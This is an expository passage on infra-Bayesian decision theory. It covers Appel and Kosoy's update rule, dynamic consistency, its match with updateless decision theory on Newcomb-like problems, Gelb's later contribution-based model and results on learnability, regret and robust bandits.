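Appel and Kosoy call P the probability of h, but warn that it is better to think of it as the scaling an update needs. If the hypothesis is a single ordinary environment, P is exactly the probability of h. P also obeys the chain rule, so P for a long history is P for its first part times P for the rest after updating on the first part. Updating in two steps therefore gives the same belief function as updating once on the whole history.

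However, the values of P for the possible observations need not add up to 1. In the example above, they add up to about 1.5. P is 0.995 for heads, although the coin is fair, and 0.5 for tails, because the agent has no decision to make there and its policy on heads is already fixed. P measures how much of the agent's value depends on what happens after h. After heads, that includes the agent's decision whether to pay, which also determines what it would have received on tails.

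P can depend on the utility function even when the agent cannot influence anything. Suppose the agent knows only that an event has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. P for the event is 0.3 if all other outcomes are worth 0, and 0.7 if they are worth 1.

P nevertheless takes the place of probability in Theorem 4, the post's analogue of Bayes' rule. Let ζ be a prior that gives hypothesis Θ_i the weight ζ_i. Updating the mixture of the hypotheses gives the same result, up to rescaling, as updating each one separately and mixing them with weights

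ζ_i P_i / Σ_j ζ_j P_j,

where P_i is the scale term for Θ_i. A hypothesis with P_i = 0, on which nothing after h makes any difference, drops out altogether. The theorem covers pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses. At least one of them must have a well-defined update after which the agent's value still depends on the utilities of the outcomes.

Suppose the agent gives equal weight to counterfactual mugging and to a fraud in which Omega asks for $100 on heads but never pays out on tails. Both hypotheses give heads a probability of one half, so a Bayesian would keep the weights equal after seeing heads. In the infra-Bayesian update, P is 0.995 for the mugging and 0.5 for the fraud, so the weights become about 0.67 and 0.33. This change compensates for rescaling each hypothesis separately, which would otherwise give the two hypotheses the wrong relative influence on the decision. It does not mean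 the agent has learned anything about which hypothesis is true. The agent chooses to pay both before and after the update.

### Dynamic consistency

Theorem 5 shows that updates are dynamically consistent for all the kinds of hypothesis in the post. The updated agent ranks any two continuations after h as it would have ranked them at the start, including ties. This requires the update to use the agent's actual utility function and the policy that the two continuations share off h.

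The proof rests on an equation between the two points of view:

value at the start = W + P × value after the update.

W and P are the same for both continuations, so when P is positive, the equation preserves their order. In counterfactual mugging, the equation gives paying a value of 0.00495 + 0.99505 × 0.4975 ≈ 0.5, the same as before the coin was tossed. When P is 0, the update is undefined, but every continuation then has the same value from the start.

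Economists had already tried to derive an updating rule from dynamic consistency. For an agent that maximises expected utility, dynamic consistency leads to Bayes' rule. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) asked what it implies for an agent that maximises its worst-case expected utility over a set of distributions. Such an agent generally cannot satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Appel and Kosoy keep dynamic consistency. As a result, the updated beliefs depend on U and π¬h, so two agents with the same Θ and the same observations can have different beliefs because their utility functions differ.

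Some readers of the sequence doubted the value of this. One asked why an agent that has seen the coin land should defer to its earlier self instead of taking the worst case over the remaining outcomes. Someone replied on the forum that the same question arises for Bayes' rule, since nothing forces an agent to respect its old prior either. Their main argument came from learning theory, where researchers evaluate a learning algorithm from the point of view of its prior. An algorithm that later abandons that point of view may no longer meet the guarantees it was designed to meet.

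Another reader thought dynamic consistency was too strong a requirement for limited agents that discover their whole model of the world was wrong. The usual argument for it is that someone could exploit an inconsistent agent with a series of bets that leave it worse off. That requires the agent to return to roughly the situation it started from, which may never happen after a fundamental change of model. The objection doesn't affect Theorem 5, but it weakens the case for requiring dynamic consistency of every agent.

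### The match with updateless decision theory

Theorem 6 compares the maximin rule with UDT. It starts from a set S of policy-dependent environments, in which the next observation may depend on the agent's whole policy. The predictor may be perfect, unreliable or absent.

S must have a uniform modulus of continuity. This means that for any ε > 0 there is a time n such that switching between any two policies that agree up to time n changes the present behaviour of every environment in S by at most ε. A finite set meets this condition if each of its environments responds only weakly to policy changes in the distant future.

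Appel and Kosoy prove that any such set gives rise to an acausal hypothesis Θ, and that for every utility function U

argmax over π of inf over e in S of E_{π·e}[U] = argmax over π of E_{Θ(π)}[U].

The left side gives the policies with the best worst case over S, and the right side gives the policies that an infra-Bayesian agent with hypothesis Θ would choose.

If S contains one environment, there is nothing to minimise over, and the left side is UDT. If S contains several, the left side is a maximin version of UDT, which can behave differently from UDT with a prior. Suppose S contains counterfactual mugging and the fraud. Paying has an expected value of $4,950 in the first and −$50 in the second, while refusing is worth $0 in both. A maximin agent therefore refuses. An agent that gave each environment a probability of one half would value paying at $2,450, so it would pay.

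Appel and Kosoy construct Θ by listing, for each policy, the distributions over histories that the environments in S produce, with λ = 1 and b = 0. They then add the mixtures, limits and other a-measures that a hypothesis must contain, none of which ever changes a worst case. The condition on S ensures that Θ is Hausdorff-continuous, meaning that nearby policies have nearby sets.

They use acausal hypotheses because S may include problems such as Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, whose correct description violates pseudocausality.

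The update also works for Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver who predicts perfectly takes a stranded agent to the city only if the agent would pay on arrival. Dying in the desert has utility 0, paying in the city 0.99, and a free ride 1. Θ assigns "city, then pay" to the policy of paying and "desert" to the policy of refusing. After the agent sees the city, the a-measure for refusing has no measure left and an offset of 0, so refusing is worth 0 and paying is worth 0.99. An agent that took its arrival as given would expect a utility of 1 from refusing.

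Much of the agreement in Theorem 6 follows from the construction, since Θ begins as a list of what each policy leads to and UDT chooses from the same list. The substantive part is the proof that the list can always be completed to a hypothesis, which guarantees that a best policy exists for a continuous utility function and lets the results on updating apply. Agreement with UDT on a single environment doesn't depend on assuming the worst case. A forum reader noted that an agent that assumed the best case, and expected an infinitely bad outcome from any misprediction, would also one-box in Newcomb's problem. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst case because this gives it a guaranteed minimum when it can't fully describe its environment.

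The post lists several other problems that the theorem covers, including the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent chooses between $5 and $10. An agent that reasons by proving theorems about its own actions can go wrong here. If it takes the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true simply because its first half is false, and a proof of this statement can lead the agent to take the $5. A belief function directly gives an outcome for each policy, so an agent that uses one compares $5 with $10 and takes the $10.

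### How this differs from evidential decision theory

A reader of a 2022 introduction to infra-Bayesianism suspected that the Nirvana trick amounted to evidential decision theory. An evidential theorist who gives zero probability to worlds where Omega is wrong would also take one box, apparently by the same reasoning. The author agreed about Newcomb's problem but pointed out that in counterfactual mugging, the evidential theorist refuses to pay after losing the coin toss. The infra-Bayesian pays because of an offset of 0.5, which the evidential theorist's calculation doesn't include.

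XOR blackmail separates the two theories in the opposite direction, since here the evidential theorist pays. Suppose the agent's house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 if either the house has termites or the agent would pay, but not both. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so the evidential theorist pays. But paying does not prevent termites, and a policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while a policy of refusing has an expected cost of $10,000. UDT and the infra-Bayesian agent therefore both refuse.

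Another reader asked why one should not keep Bayesian beliefs and adopt UDT, if the trouble was causal decision theory. A Bayesian agent using UDT would make the same choices as an infra-Bayesian agent on the problems in this section that involve a single known environment. Infra-Bayesianism adds a way to choose when the true environment is too complex to appear among the agent's hypotheses.

### What the post assumes

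The framework does not yet cover the Absent-Minded Driver, in which a driver passes two identical exits and can't remember at the second whether they have already passed one. A policy in the post assigns an action to each history, so the agent must know its own past to follow it.

The update also requires the agent to know its complete off-history policy, including what it would do in situations it will never face. Appel and Kosoy accept that no real agent knows all this, and offer the definition as a theoretical standard.

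Appel and Kosoy also describe their treatment of these decision problems as "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. An agent that starts with the belief function for counterfactual mugging will pay Omega, but Theorems 4 to 6 don't show how it could have arrived at that belief. They consider it much more interesting to ask whether an agent with a suitably broad prior could learn such a problem by facing it repeatedly.

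## Whether an agent can learn Newcomb-like problems

In 2023, a mathematician who had spent three and a half months studying infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy published a mostly critical review of it. A commenter on the review asked what the Nirvana trick contributes. The trick gives infinite utility to the cases where Omega is wrong, so the minimisation ignores them, and the commenter argued that Appel and Kosoy might as well have excluded those cases by hand. The commenter concluded that the theory only returns the answer someone put into it, and saw its trouble with Transparent Newcomb as a sign of this.

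Kosoy replied that Nirvana is unnecessary, since a model can instead set all probabilities to zero when the agent contradicts the written policy, but she considered this a detail. Newcomb-like problems interest her because they show where classical accounts of agency go wrong. She considers causal and evidential decision theory too simple to serve as those accounts, since both assume that the agent already knows how the world works. She would rather put a learning agent into the same problem repeatedly and see whether it converges to the best policy. By her account, a classical reinforcement learner does so in Newcomb's original problem but not in Newcomb-like problems generally, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably does so whenever the problem is pseudocausal.

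The commenter's point holds for an agent that starts with the right hypothesis, because whoever wrote the hypothesis has already described what each policy leads to. Kosoy's test is harder to pass because the agent has many hypotheses and is not told which one is true.

### Regret and learnability

The 2020 post ends with definitions for this test. The agent receives a reward r_n between 0 and 1 at each step n, and its utility is

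U_γ = (1 − γ) Σ γ^n r_n.

As the discount factor γ approaches 1, early mistakes matter less. An agent that gets no reward for the first 100 steps loses at most a fraction 1 − γ^100 of the maximum total discounted reward, which is 0.63 for γ = 0.99 and 0.01 for γ = 0.9999.

The regret of a policy π on a hypothesis Θ is the gap between the best worst-case value available and the worst-case value of π:

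R(π, Θ, U) = max over π* of E_{Θ(π*)}[U] − E_{Θ(π)}[U].

A class of hypotheses Θ_1, Θ_2, … is learnable if there is a policy π_γ for each γ such that, for every i,

R(π_γ, Θ_i, U_γ) → 0 as γ → 1.

The same π_γ has to work for every hypothesis in the class, so the agent must learn what it needs to know as it acts, without losing much reward. Some classes make this impossible. Suppose one of two buttons gives reward 1 forever and the other gives 0 forever, the first press is final, and the agent has one hypothesis for each arrangement. Whichever button it presses first, its regret is 1 on one of the two hypotheses. Learning theorists call such an irreversible mistake a trap.

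By Proposition 12, if a class is learnable, then policies that are optimal for a prior over the class learn it, provided the prior gives every hypothesis a positive weight ζ_i. The value of a policy under the prior is the weighted average of its values on the hypotheses, so the policy that is best under the prior also has the lowest weighted average regret. That average is at most the average regret of π_γ, which goes to 0. Since no regret is negative, the regret on each hypothesis is at most the average divided by ζ_i, so it also goes to 0. For a hypothesis with weight 0.01, an average regret of 0.0001 guarantees a regret of at most 0.01.

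The proposition doesn't identify any learnable class of Newcomb-like problems. Kosoy has since pointed out that repeated problems are easy to learn if learning time doesn't matter. The agent can treat the choice of policy as a bandit problem, in which it repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of its pick. Standard bandit algorithms then find a good policy by blind trial and error. Kosoy thinks this misses the point, because a learner should exploit regularities in the world instead of testing policies one at a time.

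### Contradictions as missing probability

Brittany Gelb worked out the version without Nirvana in 2025, in the fifth part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. The basic object is a contribution, a function θ that gives each outcome x a number between 0 and 1, with

Σ θ(x) ≤ 1.

If the values θ(x) sum to 0.9, the missing 0.1 is the probability of a logical contradiction. Gelb uses a loss L between 0 and 1 instead of a utility, so Murphy now maximises Σ θ(x)L(x). The missing probability adds nothing to this second sum, so a contradiction counts as a loss of 0, the best possible result. This is equivalent to Nirvana with a utility of 1, rather than infinite utility.

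Her model of a repeated problem has a hidden state, which consists of a policy and the observations so far in the current round. Before each round, Murphy can choose any policy for this state. While the agent acts as that policy prescribes, the problem's own probabilities determine the next observation. If the agent acts differently, all the probability on that branch disappears.

XOR blackmail, again with a 1% chance of termites, shows how the missing mass works. Gelb sets the loss at 1 for $1,000,000 of termite damage, 0.001 for paying $1,000 and 0 for losing nothing.

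| Agent's policy | Loss with "pay" written in | Loss with "refuse" written in | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 (mass 0.01 missing) | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 (mass 0.99 missing) | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the written policy is "refuse", the letter arrives only if there are termites, which has probability 0.01. An agent that pays on receiving the letter contradicts the written policy, so that 0.01 disappears. If the written policy is "pay", the letter arrives with probability 0.99, and an agent that refuses makes all 0.99 disappear. Refusing has the lower worst-case loss, and UDT also recommends it.

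If the contradictory branches were deleted by hand and the rest rescaled to add up to 1, the worst case would favour paying, because the refusing agent would be certain of termites in the "pay" model and have a loss of 1. The model gives the right answer because the remaining probability stays at 0.01.

### When the model gives the right policy

Gelb proves a theorem about when an agent that does well in this model also does well in the actual problem, where Omega predicts correctly. The condition is again called pseudocausality, but she defines it for a decision problem and its loss function, whereas the 2020 definition applies to a belief function. A problem is pseudocausal in her sense if it has an optimal policy π* such that every suboptimal policy can lead to at least one history in which the agent does something π* would not have done.

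Gelb's condition is easier to meet in some cases. One is the problem of a predictor who threatens only people who would give in. Refusing is optimal, and the only history open to someone who gives in is "threatened, gives in", which is incompatible with refusing. The problem is therefore pseudocausal in Gelb's sense, although its literal description violates the 2020 condition. A variant of Transparent Newcomb is also pseudocausal in her sense. In this variant, Omega leaves the main box empty only if the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. Gelb's model recommends the best policy, which is to take one box if the main box is empty and both if it is full. An agent with this policy finds the main box full and gets the contents of both boxes.

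According to the theorem, when a pseudocausal problem is repeated indefinitely, the lowest worst-case loss in the model converges to the lowest loss in the actual problem as γ → 1. Policies that become optimal in the model also become optimal in the actual problem.

The proof limits how much harm Murphy can do by mispredicting. If the agent follows π* in every round, pseudocausality implies that Murphy can push its loss in a round above the optimum only by writing in a policy that the agent has some chance of contradicting. Each such round leaves at most a fraction q < 1 of the remaining probability, so at most q^m is left after m harmful rounds. With q = 0.99, at most about 0.00004 is left after a thousand harmful rounds, so Murphy has almost no probability of doing harm in more rounds than that. In a run of a million rounds with little discounting, a thousand harmful rounds have little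 effect on the total loss.

Combined with the definition of learnability, this gives a conditional answer to Kosoy's test. If an agent's hypotheses include Gelb's model of a pseudocausal problem, and its regret on that model vanishes, the agent must converge to optimal behaviour in the problem. Whether its regret can vanish depends on the other hypotheses in the class.

### Noisy Transparent Newcomb over many rounds

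Repetition makes the biggest difference in Transparent Newcomb with an Omega that sometimes errs. Gelb raises the prizes to $1,000,000 in the main box and $1,000 in the other. Her Omega errs only when it should leave the main box empty, which it then fills with probability ε. The loss is 0 for leaving with $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1,000,000, about 0.999 for $1,000, and 1 for nothing.

With ε = 0.01, two policies have the same expected loss in a single round: (1, 2), which takes one box if the main box is full and both if it is empty, and (2, 2), which always takes both. (Gelb's indices put the empty box first, so she writes (1, 2) as π_{2,1}.) Murphy writes in (2, 2) against either agent. The main box is then empty with probability 0.99, and both agents leave with $1,000. If it is full, which has probability 0.01, the two-boxer takes $1,001,000, for a loss of 0, and the one-boxer contradicts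 the written policy, which also counts as a loss of 0. Both policies therefore have an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.99, and the agent has no reason to prefer one-boxing. A single round was enough to favour one-boxing under the infinite Nirvana of the 2020 post.

Over 100 rounds, the tie breaks in favor of one-boxing. If Murphy mispredicts the one-boxer every time, a single full box removes the entire history from the calculation, including the losses already suffered. The only history left is the one with 100 empty boxes, which has probability 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, so the average loss per round is also about 0.37. The two-boxer still loses an average of 0.99 per round because it never contradicts a prediction, so none of its histories are removed.

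It would be wrong to extend this calculation to longer runs by raising 0.99 to a higher power, because Murphy can do better by mispredicting in only some of the rounds. If Murphy mispredicts in m rounds out of n, the one-boxer's average loss is about

0.99^m × [0.999 × m/n + 0.001 × (1 − m/n)].

The table gives the value of m that maximises this.

| Rounds | Rounds in which Murphy mispredicts | One-boxer's average loss | Two-boxer's average loss |
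|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 99 (all 100 is almost as bad) | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 98 or 99 | 0.037 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 89 or 90 | 0.004 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

Constant misprediction over 1,000 rounds would give the one-boxer a loss of only about 0.00004, far less than the true worst case of 0.037. The one-boxer's loss converges to 0.001, the loss from collecting $1,000,000 every time, but only over a long run. A rarer error makes the run longer still, since Murphy can mispredict roughly 1/ε times before the lost probability outweighs the added loss. When ε = 0, no probability disappears and repetition doesn't help.

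### Pseudocausality as a condition of fairness

Theorem 6 covers Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor by using an acausal hypothesis. In the 2023 exchange, Kosoy leaned towards saying that we shouldn't expect agents to succeed at such problems: "There is being updateless, and then there is being too updateless." To succeed, the agent must keep following the optimal policy after an observation that its hypothesis rules out. But a learner that makes such an observation has to discard the hypothesis and act on the others it has.

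A decision theory needs a way to decide which problems count against it. Kosoy cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a problem that rewards agents for choosing the alphabetically first option. Agents that choose differently do badly, but this hardly shows that they are irrational. Kosoy proposed that a problem must be pseudocausal to count as fair, because she thinks agents can't learn without pseudocausality. She accepted the drawback that in problems without it, an agent may act in ways it would have wanted to rule out beforehand.

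The commenter disagreed, saying that a learning agent should learn to solve these problems despite the difficulties. Kosoy answered that there is "probably a literal impossibility theorem lurking there". The simplest repeated version seems to support the commenter. If Omega reads only the policy for the current round, an agent can play each of the four policies for 100 rounds and then keep whichever paid best. While the agent follows (1, 2), Omega fills the box and the agent collects $1,000,000 each round. Kosoy finds this kind of blind trial and error uninteresting, but it works, so an impossibility theorem would have to be about agents that reason from hypotheses about Omega, or predictors that look more than one round ahead.

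Kosoy also corrected herself about infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later version of the theory whose hypotheses describe a physical universe and the computations running in it. Pseudocausality is not quite the right condition in this version. A physicalist agent would one-box in a straightforward repeated version of perfect Transparent Newcomb.

A physicalist agent would still depart from UDT in more complicated cases. In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent presses button A or B and then plays Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills the box only if the agent would one-box after either button. A UDT agent one-boxes. A physicalist agent that means to press A may regard the version of itself that presses B as "not really me" and therefore unpredictable, so it may two-box. In another example, Omega fills the box according to what the agent would do after a green light, but the light is always red. A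 UDT agent's plan for green earns it the money. A physicalist agent that remembered seeing green would decide that its assumptions about the world needed revising, and might two-box whatever the colour.

### An agent that runs

In the same exchange, Kosoy described infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as a desideratum, not a concrete algorithm. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a first proof of concept in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent stores its beliefs as a finite list of a-measures, keeping only those that can determine a worst case. At each step, it computes the worst-case value of every policy in a grid, including randomised ones, and acts on the best. After each observation, it updates the a-measures with a rule like the one in the 2020 post.

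In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the probability with which the agent will one-box and has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. One-boxing earns $10α on average and two-boxing earns $(1 + 10(1 − α)), so one-boxing is better when α exceeds 0.55. At α = 0.9, the averages are $9 and $2. Over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent consistently chose the better policy, both above and below the threshold.

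This tests planning, because the agent receives the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance and, as Aryal and colleagues say, has nothing to learn. They ran no rival agents on it, but they argue in prose that a causal decision theorist would two-box, and grant that an evidential one would also one-box.

Some experiments compared infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents on bandit problems without predictors. In one, an arm with the higher chance of a reward may also carry a risk of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian agent's prior put that at 1%, its median regret was about 610, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. With the correct prior, the Bayesian agent did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.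 These experiments support worst-case reasoning when a prior may be badly wrong, but they don't show how either agent handles predictors.

The implementation handles only stateless problems, in which one round's choice does not change the situation in the next. It does not handle problems with several steps, such as XOR blackmail in Gelb's model.

In 2021, Bell and colleagues had studied agents that do have to learn. According to Aryal and colleagues' summary, learners that estimate the value of each action can converge only to ratifiable policies in Newcomb-like environments, and may not reach an optimal one. A policy is ratifiable if the agent can't gain by acting differently once the predictor expects that policy. Suppose a learner one-boxes 90% of the time, and a predictor that knows its policy exactly fills the $10 box in 90% of rounds, independently of what the learner does in each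 round. One-boxing then averages $9 and two-boxing $10. The learner shifts towards two-boxing, the predictor fills the box less often, and the learner ends up with $1 a round.

Kosoy's remark that classical learners succeed in the original problem is compatible with this if Omega predicts the actual choice, because the learner then finds that one-boxing averages $10 and two-boxing $1. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the decline to $1 because it compares whole policies, including their effect on the prediction. But it was told that effect, while the learners that Bell and colleagues studied had to rely on experience.

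### Learning from imprecise hypotheses

Kosoy has since worked mostly on simpler settings, where one can prove how fast an agent learns. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study a bandit in which each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to each arm. The learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. Regret over T rounds is the gap between the learner's total reward and T times the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis.

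Kosoy had already shown that regret of order √T is achievable for a large class of such bandits, but not that the computation was feasible. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when the hypothesis consists of linear constraints on the average outcome and the arms and outcomes each fill a ball. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, or 0.001 per round before constants. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so an efficient learner for those is unlikely.

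A simpler algorithm in the same paper, with regret of order T^(2/3), shows how an agent can learn an imprecise hypothesis. It keeps a deliberately small guess at the set of average outcomes the adversary can produce, which makes every arm look at least as good as the evidence allows. It plays the most promising arm for a block of rounds, averages the results, and enlarges the guess if the average falls outside it. The algorithm may never learn the whole set, but it doesn't need to, because outcomes the adversary never produces don't harm the agent.

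Related results exist for other kinds of learning. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David introduced a framework for prediction, also studied by Kosoy, in which each hypothesis allows a set of labels for every case and the learner has to guess one of them. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers regret bounds for Markov decision processes whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in certain sets. The agent sees the current state in those processes, but in her models of Newcomb-like problems the state includes the policy that Omega has predicted, which the agent can't see.

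None of these results gives an efficient learner for policy-dependent problems in general. The adversary in a robust bandit responds to the arm the learner plays, not to what the learner would have done after some other observation. Making every policy an arm gets around this, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of possible observations. With two actions, ten observations give 1,024 policies and 100 give about 10^30. The efficient algorithm also needs linear constraints and arms that form a ball, and a list of policies generally lacks this structure. In 2023 Kosoy wrote that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for the partially observed models that counterfactual mugging requires, though she thought it very likely that one exists. Computing the best policy is PSPACE-hard even in ordinary partially observed problems, where the transition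 probabilities are known exactly.
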